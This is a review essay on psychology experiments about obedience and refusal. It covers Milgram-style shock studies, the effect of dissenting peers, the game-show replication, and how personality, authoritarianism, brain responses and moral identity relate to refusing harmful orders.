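Bocchiaro and Zimbardo also used two rebels in one condition of their writing task, both women posing as fellow students. As soon as the experimenter said that his career mattered more to him than anyone's safety, the first woman called this unfair and "totally wrong", said she wanted nothing to do with the study, and handed back her payment. The second told him that his way of doing research was unethical, and later that she would rather leave than write a deceptive message. Participants who had still not refused sat beside the two women during the writing time and heard them repeat their objections. In this condition 76% refused, compared with 21% of those who faced the experimenter alone. After adjusting for personality differences, the odds of refusing were 12.6 times as high.

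In another condition, students only heard about refusals. The experimenter mentioned that some people had refused, including the student before them, and a highlighted note on the computer screen repeated that the previous student had decided not to write. Only 26% refused, which is not reliably different from 21%.

Burger's replication had only one, much quieter dissenter. A confederate began as the teacher while the participant watched. After giving 90 volts, the confederate said, "I don't know about this," and refused to go on, so the experimenter told the participant to take over. The confederate stayed but said nothing more. In this group, 63.3% were prepared to continue after 150 volts, compared with 70% of the group that saw nobody refuse.

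*Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015) describes how a French team moved Milgram's experiment to a television studio, with 76 adults from in and around Paris. Someone posing as a producer told each participant that they were helping to test a new game show. The participant put 27 questions to a contestant, a confederate strapped into a chair in a closed chamber, and gave him a shock for each wrong answer. The shocks rose from 20 to 460 volts in steps of 20, and the contestant got 24 answers wrong. His recorded grunts began at 80 volts and gave way to cries of pain, refusals to continue and pleas to stop the game. After 420 volts he was silent.

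The host was a weather presenter on French national television. If a participant hesitated, she could use up to five prods. Four resembled Milgram's, and the fifth was "you can't make him lose; what will the audience think?" An audience sat behind the participant. Nobody stood to win any money, because the producer had said this was only a pilot.

In the standard version, 81% of 32 participants went to the end. For another 19, a production assistant rushed onto the stage at 120 volts and asked for the game to stop because it was too immoral. The host brushed the assistant aside and carried on, and 74% of these participants went to the end.

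| Experiment | Who dissented | When | What they said | Did they stay? | Refused with dissent | Refused without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram | Two fellow teachers | After 150 and 210 volts | They would not go on against the learner's will | Yes, elsewhere in the room | 36 of 40 (90%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Writing task, peers present | Two fellow students | From the experimenter's explanation onwards | The research was wrong and unethical | Yes, beside the participant | 76 of 100 | 21 of 100 |
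| Writing task, peers absent | The previous student and some others | In earlier sessions | No reason given | Never present | 26 of 100 | 21 of 100 |
| Burger | One fellow teacher | After 90 volts, before the participant's first shock | "I don't know about this" | Yes, in silence | 11 of 30 (37%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Game show | One production assistant | At 120 volts | The game was too immoral | The host brushed the assistant aside | 5 of 19 (26%) | 6 of 32 (19%) |

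The pairs of rebels in Milgram's experiment and the writing task each raised refusal by 55 percentage points. The single dissenters in Burger's experiment and the game show each raised it by about seven, which could easily be due to chance. Both of these experiments were small and may have missed a real effect, but their 95% confidence intervals extend only to increases of about 29 points in Burger's experiment and 32 in the game show. Small samples alone are therefore unlikely to explain why the single dissenters raised refusal so much less than the pairs did.

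### Why did some dissenters achieve so little?

The obvious difference is the number of dissenters. Burger thought that seeing one person refuse gave participants too little information about what was normal, and that the norm would have been clear if they had seen ten out of ten people refuse. Miller thinks fewer than ten would be enough. Asch's participants needed only one ally, but they could already see the right answer and lacked only support for it. A teacher at a shock generator may be unsure whether stopping is right, and can dismiss a lone refuser as squeamish more easily than two who agree.

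But the comparison with Milgram can't establish this, because Burger changed several things at once. Miller notes that Burger used one refuser instead of two, that the refuser stopped before the participant had done anything, and that the refusal was less dramatic. Any of these differences could explain the weaker effect, and so could Burger's 150-volt limit. Milgram's first rebel refused at 150 volts and the second at 210, so the 90% who refused in his study include people who did so at voltages Burger's participants never reached.

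Burger read his result as a sign of how strongly the situation pushes people to obey. Miller objects that Burger could also have credited the power of the situation if seeing someone refuse had led participants to refuse.

Burger had hoped that an early refusal would make it easier for participants to stop, but it may have come too early. At 90 volts the learner has only grunted, so a teacher who quits then may look oversensitive. Milgram's first rebel left just after the learner's protest at 150 volts, when many people refuse even without seeing someone else do so, so he may have supported a decision that participants were already close to making. Miller makes a related point, that Burger's participants may not have felt torn enough to look for a way out. Burger's screening may also have removed the people who would have felt most torn.

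Early dissent did work in the writing task, where the first woman objected before the experimenter had asked for the message. But he had already shown his motives, so she had something plainly wrong to object to. Dissent may help most when people have just noticed the wrong for themselves. None of the experiments tested this by varying when the same objection was made.

The successful rebels also gave reasons, whereas Burger's refuser only sounded doubtful. But a reason is not enough on its own. The production assistant gave a moral reason in front of a whole studio and had little effect.

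The assistant was not a dissenting peer, meaning someone in the participant's own position who refuses. Milgram's rebels showed that a teacher could disobey and then sit in a corner while nothing happened to him. The assistant had no shocks to refuse and could only ask the host to stop the game. The host declined, so participants watched a protest fail. That may have made the host look stronger, whereas Milgram suspected that each successful rebel made his experimenter look weaker. In another version of the game show, the host left the stage at 80 volts and did not come back. Only 28% of the seven participants went to the end, a statistically reliable difference from the standard version despite the small group.

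Equality can't be the whole explanation either. Burger's refuser was a fellow teacher, the absent students in the writing task were also peers, and all of them refused without consequences. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo suggest two reasons why the absent students had so little influence. Hearing about a refusal is less vivid than watching one, and someone who isn't there can't disapprove if you obey. One of Milgram's participants said he had quit because he did not want to seem callous and cruel to the two men who had already refused. Burger's refuser was in the room too, but sat in silence, which shows fairly mild disapproval.

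The absent-peer condition was also a weak test of whether knowing about other refusals helps. Students heard about the refusals from the experimenter, who gave no reason for them and presented them as a failure to cooperate. By saying that people were "not always" willing, he told students that some had refused but implied that most had not. A message that most people had refused might have worked better.

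In Milgram's experiment, three people shared the teacher's work at first, so as the rebels left, the participant took on more of the work and the responsibility. He may have refused partly because he could no longer think of himself as one of a team. Milgram's result can't rule this out, because he did not run a version in which the other teachers left for an unrelated reason, such as feeling ill. The writing task makes this less likely to be the main explanation, because the effect was just as large even though each student had to write a separate message and the rebels left no work behind for the participant.

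In both experiments, two peers objected openly, gave their reasons, suffered no penalty and stayed to see what the participant did. The results don't show how much each of these contributed to refusal. A simple first test would be to repeat the writing task but have the two women leave the building after objecting. If refusal stayed near 76%, their disapproving presence would not explain it.

### Their own judgement or a new majority?

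Milgram believed that the rebels freed people to act on values they already held. Participants may instead have followed the new majority, as Asch's participants did.

Two students in the writing task gave answers that fit the second explanation. One said, "I would have wanted to write but the two girls did not want to". The other said they would have written the message if the women had not opposed it. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo also had the impression that most participants decided immediately after the women refused. They suspect that many followed a simple rule, to do what the majority does, which might have led the same people to do harm if the others had obeyed.

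Most of the refusers in Milgram's experiment denied that the rebels had been decisive. One man, who quit at the same time as the first rebel, said he had already been thinking about quitting. Four others credited the rebels, and one of them said he had not thought of stopping until the other two did. That remark fits neither explanation neatly. He may have disapproved of the shocks all along without realising that he could refuse.

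The denials are weak evidence because, as Milgram notes, people tend to play down how much their peers influence them. Asch's participants did so even when they had given in on every trial. The admissions are more believable because they are not very flattering. But there are only a few, so they can't show how common such influence was among the 76 students who refused.

When students only read about the writing task, 86% said they would refuse, and most of them gave moral reasons. If most students already thought the request was wrong, the two women had little to persuade them of, and the 76% who refused in their company seem to have done what they already wanted to do. But conformity alone could also produce the 76% figure, and asking students what they would do may itself have prompted some of the disapproval.

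In another of Milgram's conditions, he reports, participants did minor jobs while a confederate gave the shocks, and 37 of the 40 stayed to the end. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo cite this condition as evidence that an obedient companion makes people more obedient. They write that participants watched someone give every shock and that 92% then did the same. By Milgram's account, however, the participants never pressed the switches. The result shows how readily people assist with harm when someone else does the worst part, but it is poor evidence that they copy whoever is beside them.

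Bocchiaro and Zimbardo propose a better test, in which one person rebels while four or five others obey. Participants who wanted to follow the majority would obey, so any increase in refusal would need another explanation. Asch's experiments with an ally are the closest to this test so far. Participants conformed less when they had one ally, even though they were still outnumbered, so following the majority cannot explain the drop. Conformity also fell when a lone dissenter gave a different wrong answer from the majority's. This is even better evidence, because participants who then gave the right answer were copying nobody.

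Judging lines is very different from defying an experimenter, but these results make it reasonable to think that dissenters free some people to act on their own judgment. From the students' remarks, it is just as reasonable to think that others merely follow the dissenters instead of the experimenter. Someone who refuses only because two companions have refused can't be relied on to refuse when the companions are keen to go ahead.

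### Does the effect carry over?

Seeing someone dissent might help people resist a majority even after the dissenter has gone. Nemeth and Chiles (1988), in *Modelling courage*, tested this by asking people in groups of four to judge the colour of a series of blue stimuli. In some groups one person called them green every time, in others one person did so only some of the time, and in the rest nobody disagreed. Participants then judged red slides in a new setting, where a majority repeatedly called them orange.

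People who had earlier met a dissenter conformed much less, whether or not the dissenter had been consistent. Those who had met a consistent one were almost completely independent. The dissenter had wrongly called the blue stimuli "green", which didn't help with answering a red slide, so participants can't have been copying. They may have learned that they could disagree with everyone else without coming to harm.

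In the writing task, news of an earlier refusal had almost no effect. This may differ from the result of Nemeth and Chiles's colour experiment because their participants saw the dissent for themselves, whereas the students only heard about it. But the studies also differ in most other ways. In the colour experiment, nobody gave an order and a wrong answer would have harmed nobody. The experiment shows that people can become more independent of their equals, but that might not make them readier to defy someone in charge. It could even make refusal less likely, because a participant who had learned to ignore the rest of the group might also ignore two fellow teachers who get up and leave.

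The experiments with Milgram's rebels and the two students measured refusal only while the dissenters were in the room. To test whether seeing someone refuse also helps people refuse later, researchers could have participants watch a peer refuse a harmful order, then some days later give each of them a different order with nobody else there.

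## Which traits, feelings and beliefs separate those who refuse from those who obey?

In the control condition of the writing task, every student was alone with the same experimenter, yet 21 refused and 79 wrote the message. The experimenter may have made the request slightly differently each time, but most of the difference presumably came from the students. Milgram was certain that obedience had a complex basis in personality, but wrote in his 1974 book, "I know we have not found it."

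### Personality and politics

Milgram and his research assistant, Alan Elms, gave questionnaires to some of the people who had taken part in Milgram's first four experiments, and published the results in 1966. According to Bègue and colleagues, those who had obeyed fully scored higher on the California F scale, an early measure of authoritarian attitudes. They also scored higher on a scale of social responsibility, which most people would count as a virtue. All of them already knew whether they had obeyed, which may have affected their answers.

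Bègue's team tried again with people from the game-show experiment. About eight months after the show, interviewers phoned them and, without mentioning the show, offered €20 for taking part in what sounded like an opinion poll. The team analysed answers from 35 men and 31 women, leaving out the group whose host had walked off the stage. A list of 40 adjectives measured the "Big Five" personality traits, which are conscientiousness, agreeableness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness.

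Conscientious people, who tend to be dutiful and organised, had given stronger shocks (*r* = 0.34), as had agreeable people, who dislike upsetting others (*r* = 0.26). The other three traits were almost unrelated to shock strength. The squared correlations suggest that conscientiousness is associated with about 12% of the variation in shock strength and agreeableness with about 7%.

Bègue and colleagues had predicted this because both traits make people responsive to what others expect of them. On their account, qualities that make someone a good friend or colleague can also make them useful to a bad authority. But an agreeable person might equally have wanted to please the contestant, who was begging to be let out. The host may have had more influence because she was on the stage, while the contestant was behind a closed door.

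In a second experiment, by contrast, more conscientious people were more reluctant to obey. Southard (2014), in *Who Will Defy Authority?*, found too little variation in obedience to compare people who refused with people who obeyed, so she counted how many prods each participant needed and noted when the first one came. No other Big Five trait was linked to reluctance. Both results can be true, since a conscientious person might object early and still finish a job he had agreed to do.

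The game show correlations could also be due to chance. Only about 16 of the 69 people in the three groups that Bègue's team surveyed had stopped before the end, so the results depend heavily on how those 16 described themselves. The 95% confidence interval for the agreeableness correlation runs from 0.03 to 0.47, so the true relation could be anywhere from negligible to strong.

Effects found in small studies also tend to be overestimates. With 66 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.15, most studies of this size will miss it, and those that detect it will overestimate it. This may be why the traits linked to obedience differ so much between studies. Bègue and colleagues mention studies that found links with trustfulness, hostility and social intelligence, and say that some of this research fell below minimal standards.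 They also note that in the original Dutch version of the writing task, none of the standard personality measures separated those who refused from those who obeyed.

Political views were about as strongly linked to obedience in the game show as conscientiousness was. People placed themselves on a scale from 1 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right), and those further to the left had tended to give weaker shocks (*r* = 0.32 between right-wing views and shock strength).

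The interviewers also asked whether people had signed petitions, attended lawful demonstrations, joined unofficial strikes or occupied buildings, or might do so. Bègue and colleagues report that women who were readier to do these things had given weaker shocks. The size of the correlation was 0.38 for women and 0.01 for men. This result is much shakier, because a gap like that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The published scoring is also confusing. It gives the most points to people who have done these things, and people with more points gave stronger shocks, which would mean that activists gave *stronger* shocks. The team probably scored the answers the other way round, because otherwise the results would also mean that right-wing participants were the readiest to strike and protest.

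Burger measured two more traits in his replication: desire for control and empathic concern, or feeling for people in trouble. According to Psychology Rocks' *Factors affecting obedience*, refusers in the base group scored higher on desire for control, and people with a strong desire for control showed reluctance sooner. Neither was true in the group that first saw someone else refuse, but the two groups contained only 12 and 11 refusers, so chance could explain the difference. *Replicating Milgram* also reports some evidence that empathic concern affected how participants responded.

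Elms (2009) questioned how closely Burger had replicated Milgram. Burger's sessions stopped at 150 volts, so they could not reveal a personality trait that leads people to refuse only when the learner screams or falls silent.

### Authoritarianism and the two rebels

The Palermo writing task provides better evidence because it was much larger. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo gave 500 of their students a questionnaire on authoritarianism, an attitude that combines submission to established authority, hostility to the people that authority targets and attachment to convention. Students rated their agreement with 14 statements from −2 to +2. One statement was that the country will be great if people honour their forefathers, do what the authorities tell them and get rid of the "rotten apples". The published scores appear to use a scale from 0 to 56. The average was 18.8 and nobody scored above 48.

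Students who refused averaged 17.0 on authoritarianism, and those who obeyed averaged 20.2, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. If we picked one student from each group at random, the obedient student would be the more authoritarian about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if authoritarianism made no difference.

Each extra point on the authoritarianism scale lowered the odds of refusing by about 4% (odds ratio 0.961). Ten points, roughly one standard deviation, lowered them by a third (0.961¹⁰ ≈ 0.67). The presence of the two rebellious students multiplied the odds of refusing by 12.6. A student would have to score about 63 points lower in authoritarianism to match that effect (ln 12.6 / −ln 0.961 ≈ 2.533 / 0.040), which is more than the scale's full range of 56 points.

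Bocchiaro and Zimbardo's published coefficients also let us calculate how likely students with different scores were to refuse.

| Authoritarianism score | Predicted refusal, alone | Predicted refusal, with two rebels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest in the study) | 35% | 87% |
| 19 (about average) | 20% | 76% |
| 48 (highest in the study) | 7% | 50% |

The most authoritarian student, when seated beside two rebels, was therefore more likely to refuse than the least authoritarian student alone. These predictions assume that authoritarianism changes the odds of refusal by the same factor in every condition. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo tested this assumption and found no reliable evidence against it.

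These results do not show that the situation always matters more than the person. When students only heard about earlier refusals, their odds of refusing rose by a factor of 1.39, about the same change as an eight-point difference in authoritarianism, and the increase could be due to chance. Researchers can also make a situation more powerful, but they have to work with the traits their participants already have. Most of these undergraduates scored well below the middle of the authoritarianism scale, and a more varied group might have shown a larger effect of authoritarianism.

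Correlations allow a rough comparison between the effects of personality and situation. Bègue and colleagues cite an estimate that Milgram's changes to the situation had effects equivalent to correlations of 0.30 to 0.40, about the same as for conscientiousness in the game show. A pair of rebels had a larger effect, equivalent to about 0.57 in Milgram's experiment and 0.55 in the writing task. The correlation for authoritarianism is only about 0.17. The Dutch study, with 149 students, would have missed a correlation that weak about half the time, so its failure to find personality differences is not strong evidence that there were none.

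Bocchiaro and Zimbardo suggest that less authoritarian students paid more attention to what the experimenter was asking and less to his position, but they did not test this. The link between authoritarianism and obedience is not very surprising, since the questionnaire asks people fairly directly whether they think authorities deserve obedience.

The timing of the questionnaire is also a problem, because students filled it in just after they had written the message or refused. Someone who has just obeyed an authority may be more willing to agree that people should do as they are told. If so, groups in which more students obeyed should have scored higher. The control group did average slightly higher than the group with two rebels (19.2 against 18.3), but a gap of that size could easily be chance, so the data are too imprecise to show whether obeying changed the answers.

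### Men and women

Sex makes little or no difference. Men and women in Palermo were equally likely to refuse, and an analysis of 500 students would very likely have shown a large difference if there were one. Burger also found no difference, and neither did Milgram in his standard set-up. In the game show, men averaged 417 volts and women 384, but with 66 people that gap could easily be due to chance.

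The finding about sex is firmer than most of what psychologists know about who refuses, because obeying or refusing can't change a person's sex. Most of the other findings depend on questionnaires that people answered after they had obeyed or refused, so their behaviour may have influenced their answers.

### Pain, conflict and responsibility

Emilie Caspar and her collaborators have studied what happens in people while they receive and carry out orders, rather than their general traits. For *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context* (2022), Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama recruited 144 Rwandan students born after the 1994 genocide and tested half of them in Rwanda and half in Belgium. The students took turns giving each other real shocks on command, as in Caspar's earlier experiment, while electrodes on their scalps recorded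 their brain activity.

Students in Belgium refused 36% of the orders to give a shock, compared with 4% for students in Rwanda. Caspar and colleagues found more deference to authority among the students in Rwanda, but the groups differed in many other ways, including the political system they lived under. Only four of the 72 students tested in Rwanda were women, because the electrode cap did not fit over a common braided hairstyle. Caspar and colleagues warn against using the results to explain the Rwandan genocide.

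People who refused more often had a stronger brain response when they saw a shock make the victim's hand twitch, and they reported feeling more responsible during the task. After hearing an order, they also had weaker theta activity, a slow brain rhythm, at the front of the head, which the researchers interpret as paying less attention to the experimenter. When they did obey an order to shock, this activity was stronger than in other participants just before they pressed the button, which the researchers interpret as a sign of conflict between two choices.

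The team then put its main measures into one analysis to see which still predicted refusal when the others were held constant. The table gives standardised coefficients, so that measures in different units can be compared.

| Measure | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Feeling of responsibility | 0.32 |
| Brain activity before obeying ("conflict") | 0.31 |
| Submission to authority | −0.22 |
| Brain response to the victim's pain | 0.16 |
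| Family's suffering in the genocide | 0.12 (could be chance) |
| Moral concern about harm | 0.08 (could be chance) |
| Brain activity after hearing the order ("attention") | −0.07 (could be chance) |

The result for submission fits the Palermo finding on authoritarianism, although the task and the questionnaire were different.

Only 10 of the 72 students tested in Rwanda refused any order to shock, too few to analyse separately, so the researchers combined the two countries. Anything that differs between the countries can then look like a cause of refusal. For example, the "conflict" signal was about three times as strong in Belgium as in Rwanda, so it may partly reflect where students were tested rather than why some students in Belgium refused and others didn't. Responsibility ratings don't have this problem because they were similar in both countries.

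Students rated their responsibility only once, at the end, so their ratings may have been influenced by what they had already done. Caspar and colleagues acknowledge that people who had sent many shocks may have played down their responsibility to protect their self-image. People who had mostly refused had no such reason to play it down, and might have been glad to take credit. Feeling responsible may well make people refuse, but the ratings would look much the same if refusing made people feel responsible.

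The evidence on the brain response to pain has a similar weakness. People who always refused had no shocks to watch, so the team added a final block in which a computer gave 14 shocks while everyone watched. By then, a fully obedient student had already seen 64 shocks and may have become used to them. The weaker response could therefore be a result of obeying.

Caspar's team also tried to measure indirectly how much control the students felt over their actions. People tend to judge the delay between an action and its result as shorter when they acted voluntarily, so the students estimated the delay between pressing a button and hearing a beep. But 78 of the 144 could not tell short delays from long ones well enough for their answers to be usable. Among the rest, the estimates did not predict refusal.

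### Officer cadets

Soldiers have to follow orders as part of their job, but the law also requires them to refuse some. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025) compared 53 cadets from Belgium's Royal Military Academy with 56 civilians from an earlier study. Each participant lay in a brain scanner and received orders to shock a stranger in another room, who was actually working with the researchers. Participants had seen the researchers find the level of current that hurt him, but the researchers then secretly lowered it until it only made his hand twitch.

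Cadets refused less than civilians. In one session, 62% of cadets and 75% of civilians refused in at least a tenth of the trials. In the other, 66% of cadets and 71% of civilians did. The overall difference was only just statistically significant. The researchers had told participants that they did not have to follow the instructions, because nobody refused in pilot sessions in the scanner, apparently for fear of spoiling the study.

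Five civilians often gave shocks when the experimenter had told them not to, which earned them extra money, but no cadet did this. The cadets seem to have been more inclined to follow orders, whether to give a shock or to withhold one.

Money might also explain the difference. Each shock earned five cents, which civilians kept. Cadets may not earn extra income during working hours, so their money went to a charity of their choice. A cadet who pressed the button could tell himself it was for a good cause. Cadets also chose a military career, so even if the difference in obedience is real, it may have existed before their training.

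Cadets who refused more often tended to say afterwards that they had felt worse and sorrier about the shocks they gave, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.65. These links were stronger among cadets than among civilians. Refusal was more weakly linked to feeling responsible, with a correlation of about 0.3 in both groups.

Much the same brain network was active in cadets and civilians. Among cadets, though, refusal was more strongly linked to activity in the insula, a region involved in emotion, when they decided to obey. Among civilians, it was more strongly linked to activity in some regions that help people take another person's perspective. Tricoche and colleagues suggest that cadets need an emotional push to refuse, while civilians rely more on reasoning about the victim's point of view. They add that each region has many functions, so researchers can't tell from activity there what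 someone was thinking. The study had only 50 usable cadet scans and compared 17 regions, so this idea needs testing before anyone relies on it.

### Did refusers simply believe the shocks were real?

Milgram's refusers may simply have been the people who believed the shocks were real, and no kinder or less submissive than anyone else. If so, some of the traits that seem to predict obedience might actually predict suspicion that the shocks were fake.

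*Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) describes an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata that supports this. In 18 of the 23 variations, participants who said they had fully believed they were hurting the learner gave lower shocks on average than the rest. If belief made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about one time in a hundred.

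PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes an earlier analysis of 91 conversations that Milgram's staff recorded immediately after the sessions. Most of the obedient participants justified continuing by saying they had believed the learner was not really being harmed. Perry concludes that people were making commonsense judgements about a scenario that convinced only some of them, and that obedience was less automatic than Milgram claimed.

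But all of these people were explaining themselves after the event. A man who has just given 450 volts to someone who screamed and then fell silent has a strong reason to say he never believed it, and he may come to think so sincerely, while a man who stopped at 150 volts has good reason to say he did. Their answers would differ in the way Murata found even if both had believed it equally at the time. The recorded conversations left less time for memories to change than a later questionnaire would, but the need for an excuse was probably greatest just after the session.

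Continuing may also have led participants to doubt that the shocks were real. Those who went past 300 volts saw the experimenter stay calm while a man with a heart condition apparently collapsed, which is a good reason to suspect a trick. Those who stopped at 150 volts never saw this. A participant could have believed in the shocks at 150 volts and become sceptical only later.

The "not fully believing" group includes people who had only a slight doubt that the shocks were real, and a person who thinks the shocks are probably real is still taking a terrible risk by continuing. Even those who said the learner was not really being harmed may have believed he was in pain, since the experimenter had ruled out only permanent damage.

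Believing that the shocks were real probably made some difference, since it is easier to press a switch that you think does nothing. But Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) argue in *True believers* that disbelief can't be the general explanation for obedience, because it does not easily account for how people behaved in Milgram's experiments and the many replications, and it fits poorly with what participants said about their experience. Men who thought the shocks were fake would have had little reason to sweat and tremble.

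Experiments without fake shocks are more convincing than either side's reading of Milgram's questionnaires. The writing task had no shock machine for participants to doubt, and none of the 500 students Bocchiaro and Zimbardo questioned afterwards had worked out what the study was about. Most of those who faced the experimenter alone still wrote the message. The 72 students Caspar tested in Rwanda knew that the shocks were real, because each of them received shocks as well as giving them. Of these students, 62 never refused an order to give a shock, though the shocks were far milder than Milgram's appeared to be, which may have made them easier to give.

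## Do people with a strong moral identity or conviction refuse more often?

Most students who only read about the writing task said they would refuse, usually for moral reasons, but few of those who faced the experimenter alone refused. Most people can evidently tell that such a request is wrong, so those who refuse may be the ones who care most about being moral.

Psychologists used to focus more on how well people reason about moral questions. Lawrence Kohlberg, building on Jean Piaget's work, thought that more sophisticated reasoning led to better behaviour, although he never claimed that reasoning was enough. Aquino and Reed (2002), in *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity*, argued that people who reason well may still do nothing if being moral isn't part of how they see themselves. They wrote a questionnaire to measure moral identity, or how central being moral is to a person's sense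 of self.

### Measuring moral identity

Aquino and Reed first asked 228 business students to list the qualities of a moral person. They kept the nine that at least 30% of the students mentioned: caring, compassionate, fair, friendly, generous, helpful, hardworking, honest and kind. People who take the questionnaire read this list, picture someone with these qualities, and rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

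Five of the statements measure the private part of moral identity, which Aquino and Reed call internalization. One of them is "Being someone who has these characteristics is an important part of who I am." The other five measure the public part, symbolization, which is how much people show these qualities to others. One of these is "I often wear clothes that identify me as having these characteristics."

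Nearly everyone gets a high private score. Among 347 University of Delaware alumni, the average was 4.6 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.4. This narrow range makes it hard to tell a deeply committed person from someone who would feel awkward saying that kindness doesn't matter. Public scores varied more, around an average of 3.1.

Private scores also change from month to month. When 148 students answered the questionnaire twice, four to six weeks apart, their two private scores correlated at 0.49, compared with 0.71 for the public scores. Aquino and Reed think this is because moral identity comes to mind more in some situations than in others. But if almost everyone scores between 4 and 5, small changes in mood could also change how people rank. A score from one day therefore only roughly predicts how someone will see themselves in a laboratory weeks later.

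The list of qualities may be a bigger problem for predicting refusal, because it leaves out courage and independence. The students' longer list of 19 also left them out, but included "loyal" and "dependable". Someone who is friendly, helpful and hardworking may be more likely to cooperate with an experimenter. In the French game show, agreeable and conscientious people gave stronger shocks. A strong moral identity might therefore make people both more compassionate towards the victim and more helpful to the experimenter.

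### How well does moral identity predict behaviour?

Aquino and Reed asked 330 of the alumni whether they had done any voluntary work in the past two years, such as feeding the hungry or visiting patients in a nursing home. About 61% had. Each extra point on the private scale roughly doubled the odds of having volunteered (odds ratio 2.04), but someone with the average score of 4.58 can't gain another point. An increase of one standard deviation (0.42 points) raised the odds by about 35% (2.04^0.42 ≈ 1.35). On the public scale, an increase of one standard deviation raised them by about 47%.

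People may exaggerate their good works, so Aquino and Reed also observed what people did. Three months after 145 high school students had filled in the questionnaire, their teacher invited them to bring food for the needy, told them that donating would not affect their grades, and secretly noted who gave. A student's sex predicted donations better than either part of moral identity did.

This is a poor guide to refusal anyway, because the teacher was asking for the good deed, so a principled student and an obedient one would both have brought cans of soup. Aquino and Reed recognised this problem and adjusted for how easily each student was influenced. But a test of refusal needs an authority who asks for something bad, so that obedient and principled people act differently.

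The best summary of this research is *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?* (Hertz and Krettenauer, 2016). Hertz and Krettenauer gathered 112 studies with 34,662 participants, dropped one with an extreme result, and found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. Results varied widely between studies.

A correlation of 0.22 means that moral identity is associated with about 5% of the variation in behaviour (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Suppose that half of all people would refuse an order, that moral identity predicts refusal as well as it predicts the behaviour in these studies, and that both moral identity and the inclination to refuse follow a bell curve. Then about 57% of the people in the upper half for moral identity would refuse, and about 43% of those in the lower half. Using the questionnaire to guess who would refuse would give the right answer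 about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Other measures predict behaviour about as well as moral identity does. Hertz and Krettenauer compare their result with correlations of about 0.18 for how bad children and adolescents expect to feel after doing wrong, and 0.21 for the average effect in social psychology. They also note that the quality of people's moral judgement explains no more than 10% of the variation in behaviour. These figures give little support to some psychologists' expectation that moral identity would predict behaviour much better than moral reasoning does.

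The correlation was 0.25 when participants reported their own past behaviour and 0.17 when researchers observed what people did. The difference is borderline, but in the direction we would expect if people who like to think of themselves as good also like to describe their behaviour as good. The lower correlation is about the same as the one between authoritarianism and obedience in the Palermo writing task.

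Ten studies used methods other than self-report. Some timed how quickly people associated themselves with moral words, and six tried to bring morality to mind just before participants had to act. The average correlation in these ten studies was only 0.11. Hertz and Krettenauer suggest that a brief reminder has less influence than existing differences between people. If so, reminding people to be good may do little to make them refuse.

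Very little of this evidence is about people under direct orders. Hertz and Krettenauer sorted behaviour into helping others, avoiding antisocial acts such as aggression, and behaving ethically towards an organisation. None of these categories is about refusing an order. The last one includes "organizational citizenship", or being a good colleague, which in an obedience experiment may mean continuing to obey.

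The correlation might be weaker under orders. Hertz and Krettenauer cite a review of hundreds of studies which found that attitudes predict behaviour better when social pressure is weak, and Milgram's experimenter applied a lot of pressure. On the other hand, a screaming man is much harder to ignore than a collection box for tinned food, and may remind people more forcefully of what they think a decent person would do. Researchers could find out by giving people the questionnaire some weeks before an obedience experiment, so that their behaviour in the experiment can't affect their answers.

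A strong moral identity could even make it easier to continue. Hertz and Krettenauer describe research on "moral licensing", in which people who feel they have already shown themselves to be good become more willing to behave badly. A teacher in Milgram's experiment who has pleaded on the learner's behalf may feel he has done the decent thing, and then press the next switch. This might help explain why so many participants protested and carried on, but it is speculation, because licensing researchers did not study people under orders.

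### Convictions about a single issue

People who rarely think about whether they are moral may still be certain that torture is wrong. Psychologists call this a moral conviction, the belief that something is a matter of right and wrong rather than taste or custom. People can also hold strong opinions without moral conviction. In *Opposing torture*, Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) give the example of someone who hates the idea of eating insects and thinks it personally important never to eat one, but doesn't believe that eating insects is immoral.

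They expected moral conviction to protect people against the two usual reasons for conforming, wanting to be accepted and wanting to be right. Someone who thinks torture is evil may not want the approval of people who support it. He is also unlikely to look to them for the correct answer, because he sees the wrongness of torture as a plain fact.

Earlier studies had found some evidence that moral conviction makes adults defer less to authorities and the law. Aramovich and colleagues cite several, including one by Skitka, Bauman and Lytle from 2009. But they point out that such studies often measure what people think of the authority, or what they intend to do, rather than what they actually do, which can be different. When Matthew Hornsey and colleagues told students that most of their fellow students disagreed with them, those with strong moral convictions said they were more willing to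 speak out, but they did not behave any differently.

Aramovich and colleagues recruited psychology students who had said in advance that they opposed using "stress techniques" on suspected terrorists. The question named waterboarding, sleep deprivation and hanging people from ropes in painful positions. The students also rated how much their view reflected their core moral values and beliefs about right and wrong. The researchers excluded seven students who suspected a trick, leaving 163.

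Each student sat at a computer, expecting to exchange opinions about torture on screen with four other people and then discuss it with them face to face a few minutes later. The program simulated the other four and always had the student answer last. In one version, all four supported torture, with varying enthusiasm. In the other, the third of the four slightly opposed it. After answering, the student clicked a button to disconnect from the group and gave an opinion again in private.

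Most of them gave way. About 80% expressed less opposition than before, 17% expressed the same amount, and 2% expressed more. On a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), their average rose from −2.28 beforehand to −0.20 in front of the group, close to neutral. In private it was still only −0.23.

Students with stronger moral convictions gave way less. Each extra point of conviction, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with 0.32 points less movement towards supporting torture, after Aramovich and colleagues adjusted for how certain the students were, how important they thought the issue was, and how religious their view was. Students with religious convictions were no more resistant and, if anything, moved slightly further towards torture when answering in front of the group.

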